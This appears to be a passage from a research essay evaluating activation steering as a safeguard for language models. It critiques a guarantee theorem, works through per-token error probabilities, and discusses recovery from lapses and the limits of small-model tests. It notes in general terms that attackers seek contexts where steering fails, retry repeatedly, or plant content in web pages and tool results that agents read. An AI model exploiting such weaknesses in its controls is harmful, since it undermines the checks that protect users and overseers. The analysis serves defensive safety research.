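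Wolf and colleagues conclude that a strong enough vector guarantees an aligned answer to any attack, if the first assumption holds. Bas and Novak's strongest vectors instead made the trait fade and the text incoherent. The theorem sorts every answer into two classes, so it has no separate class for incoherent text.

The guarantee also depends on how often the model's answers are aligned without steering. If only 0.5% are, r = 1 guarantees only 3.6%, so the gain is slow at first in the cases where a developer most needs it.

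### Small risks repeated over many tokens

Suppose a steered model makes a serious error with probability 0.1% at each token, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error in 1,000 tokens is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error over 10,000 tokens is 99.995%. Keeping that chance to 1% over 1,000 tokens would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 per token.

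Tokens aren't independent, so the average error rate per token doesn't determine what share of replies contain an error. Suppose each reply has 1,000 tokens. If 1% of replies have a 10% error rate at every token and the rest have no errors, the average rate is 0.1% per token and about 1% of replies contain an error. If every reply contains exactly one error, the average is the same but all replies are affected. With that average, the share of affected replies can be anywhere from 0.1%, if every token in those replies is wrong, to 100%.

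Errors in text probably cluster, because each token becomes part of the context for the next. In McKenzie and colleagues' test, a model whose reply began off-topic usually didn't openly correct itself. If errors do cluster, 63% would be too high an estimate of the share of replies affected in ordinary use, but the affected replies would be worse.

The calculation gives a valid upper limit if the chance of a first error is at most 0.1% at every token, whatever the earlier text was. Errors then don't need to be independent, but this condition is much harder to establish than an average error rate. An attacker looks for the contexts in which the rate is highest. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes 63% after 100 independent attempts.

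How readily a model recovers from a lapse also matters. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 0.1% per token and returns with probability 10% per token. In the long run it spends about 1% of its tokens off track, but a 1,000-token text still has a 63% chance of at least one lapse. That may be acceptable for tone or style, but a single lapse may cause serious harm when an agent can delete files or send money.

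### Larger models and longer tasks

The language models in these experiments had between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters, and several date from 2024 or earlier. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) describes current models as having trillions of parameters and increasingly using external tools. Even a model with one trillion parameters is 125 times the size of the one in the 50-behavior study and 14 times the size of the largest McKenzie and colleagues tested. Only that largest model recovered at a substantial rate, and the experiments can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training, so we can't infer from them how a much larger model would respond.

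The tests also mostly score single replies to short prompts. *SteeringSafety* includes one check of reasoning over long contexts, which found minimal side effects, but reading a long text once is different from steering a model through thousands of tokens of its own reasoning. Short tests don't show whether a steered model is more likely to recover from a slight loss of coherence as it checks its work or to base later steps on an early mistake.

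For agents, the disturbance includes web pages, tool results and messages from other people, any of which an attacker may have written. A useful test would steer an agent through whole tasks and record when the first error occurs, whether the agent recovers and what the error changes outside the conversation.
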